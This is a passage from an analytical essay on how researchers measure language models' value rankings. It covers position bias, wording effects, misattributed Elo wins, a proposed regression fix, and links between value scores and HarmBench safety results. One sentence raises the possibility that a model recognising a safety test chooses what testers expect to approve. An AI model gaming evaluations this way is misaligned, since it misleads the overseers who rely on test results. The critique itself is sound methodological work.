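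$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j + \alpha)}}$$

Here *i* is the option shown first, and each β measures how much the model favours an option. If the model favours both options equally, only α affects its choice. The table shows how often several models would then choose the first option, calculated from the published values of α.

| Model | Quora questions | GDPval tasks |
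|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

The formula removes the average effect of position from the scores, but it can't recover preferences from choices a model made only by position. Llama 3.3 70B almost always picks the first GDPval task, whatever it is, so its scores depend on the few exceptions. The problem is much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that reason before answering were less biased on average, so position bias is a much weaker objection to their scores.

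Position bias also affects claims about coherence. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.65 between capability and cycles. Without the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakens to −0.43 and is no longer statistically significant. A model that follows position instead of content will produce cycles, so part of the apparent growth in coherence may just be a decline in position bias.

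Wording is harder to correct for, because there is no complete list of ways to ask a question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys meant to measure which culture's values a model shares. They tested whether the results are stable when the survey's design changes, whether a model's position on a few issues predicts its position on others, and whether prompts can reliably make it represent a particular culture. They conclude that such surveys have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks.

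The first two of their tests apply equally to the 16 values. The evidence on stability is mixed. Adding definitions of the values to Chiu's abstract questions hardly changed the rankings, with correlations of 0.98 for GPT-4o and 0.99 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rankings varied much more across the five wordings, and allowing neutral answers changed the results substantially.

It is also doubtful that a ranking extends to new situations. When Chiu and colleagues separated the dilemmas by who was affected, ten models ranked privacy an average of 5.9 places higher for humans than for other AI systems. The ranking of justice differed by 6.9 places. This doesn't make the models inconsistent, since a person may reasonably care more about a patient's privacy than a computer program's. But it is too vague to conclude that a model values privacy without specifying whose privacy.

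### Crediting the right value

The Elo calculation gives a win to every value on the chosen side, although the model may have acted on only one of them. Suppose a model always chooses the truthful action and pays no attention to privacy. If privacy supports the truthful action in 80 dilemmas out of 100 and the other action in 20, privacy will win 80% of its contests and wrongly appear to be a strong priority.

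The human check on the data doesn't rule this out. Two people per item rated how well the listed values supported each action in 150 dilemmas, and their ratings averaged 4.25 out of 5. This confirms that the values fit the actions, but it doesn't show that those values explain the model's choices.

A better analysis would estimate the effects of all the values together, much as style control separates length from other reasons for a vote:

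$$P(\text{action 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_v w_v x_v}}$$

For each value *v*, *x<sub>v</sub>* is 1 if it supports action 1, −1 if it supports action 2, and 0 if it supports neither or both. The weight *w<sub>v</sub>* is the effect of that value on the choice. In the example, the 20 dilemmas that set privacy against truthfulness would show that privacy has no influence, because the model chooses truthfulness in all of them. With 3,000 dilemmas, many pairs of values should support different actions often enough for the method to separate their effects. It would still miss any reason that Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't list.

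Defenders of the method can reply that a ranking is useful if it predicts other behaviour, whatever the reasons for the model's choices. Chiu and colleagues compared 28 models' value scores with their results on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests. Models that favoured privacy, respect or truthfulness tended to be safer (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51), while those that favoured care, sustainability or learning tended to be less safe (−0.48 to −0.55).

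This is the best evidence that the choices reflect something beyond the dilemmas, because HarmBench uses different scenarios and concerns misuse by people. The evidence is still modest. The team tested 16 values, and only the correlation for sustainability would clearly survive a correction for that many tests. Several of the 28 models also came from the same families, so they are not independent cases. A general tendency towards caution could produce both the safer answers and the preference for privacy. The dilemmas also came from questions about AI risk, so a model that recognises a safety test may choose what it expects the testers to approve of.

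Experiments that change one fact at a time would give stronger evidence about a particular value. Suppose a model refuses to open a patient's records, even though doing so would speed up a study. Researchers could rewrite the dilemma so that the patient has already published the records. If the model refused because of privacy, it should now be more willing to open them, but not if it was avoiding anything medical. The researchers could then give the model a real computer task in which reading someone's private file would save time, and see whether it opens the file.
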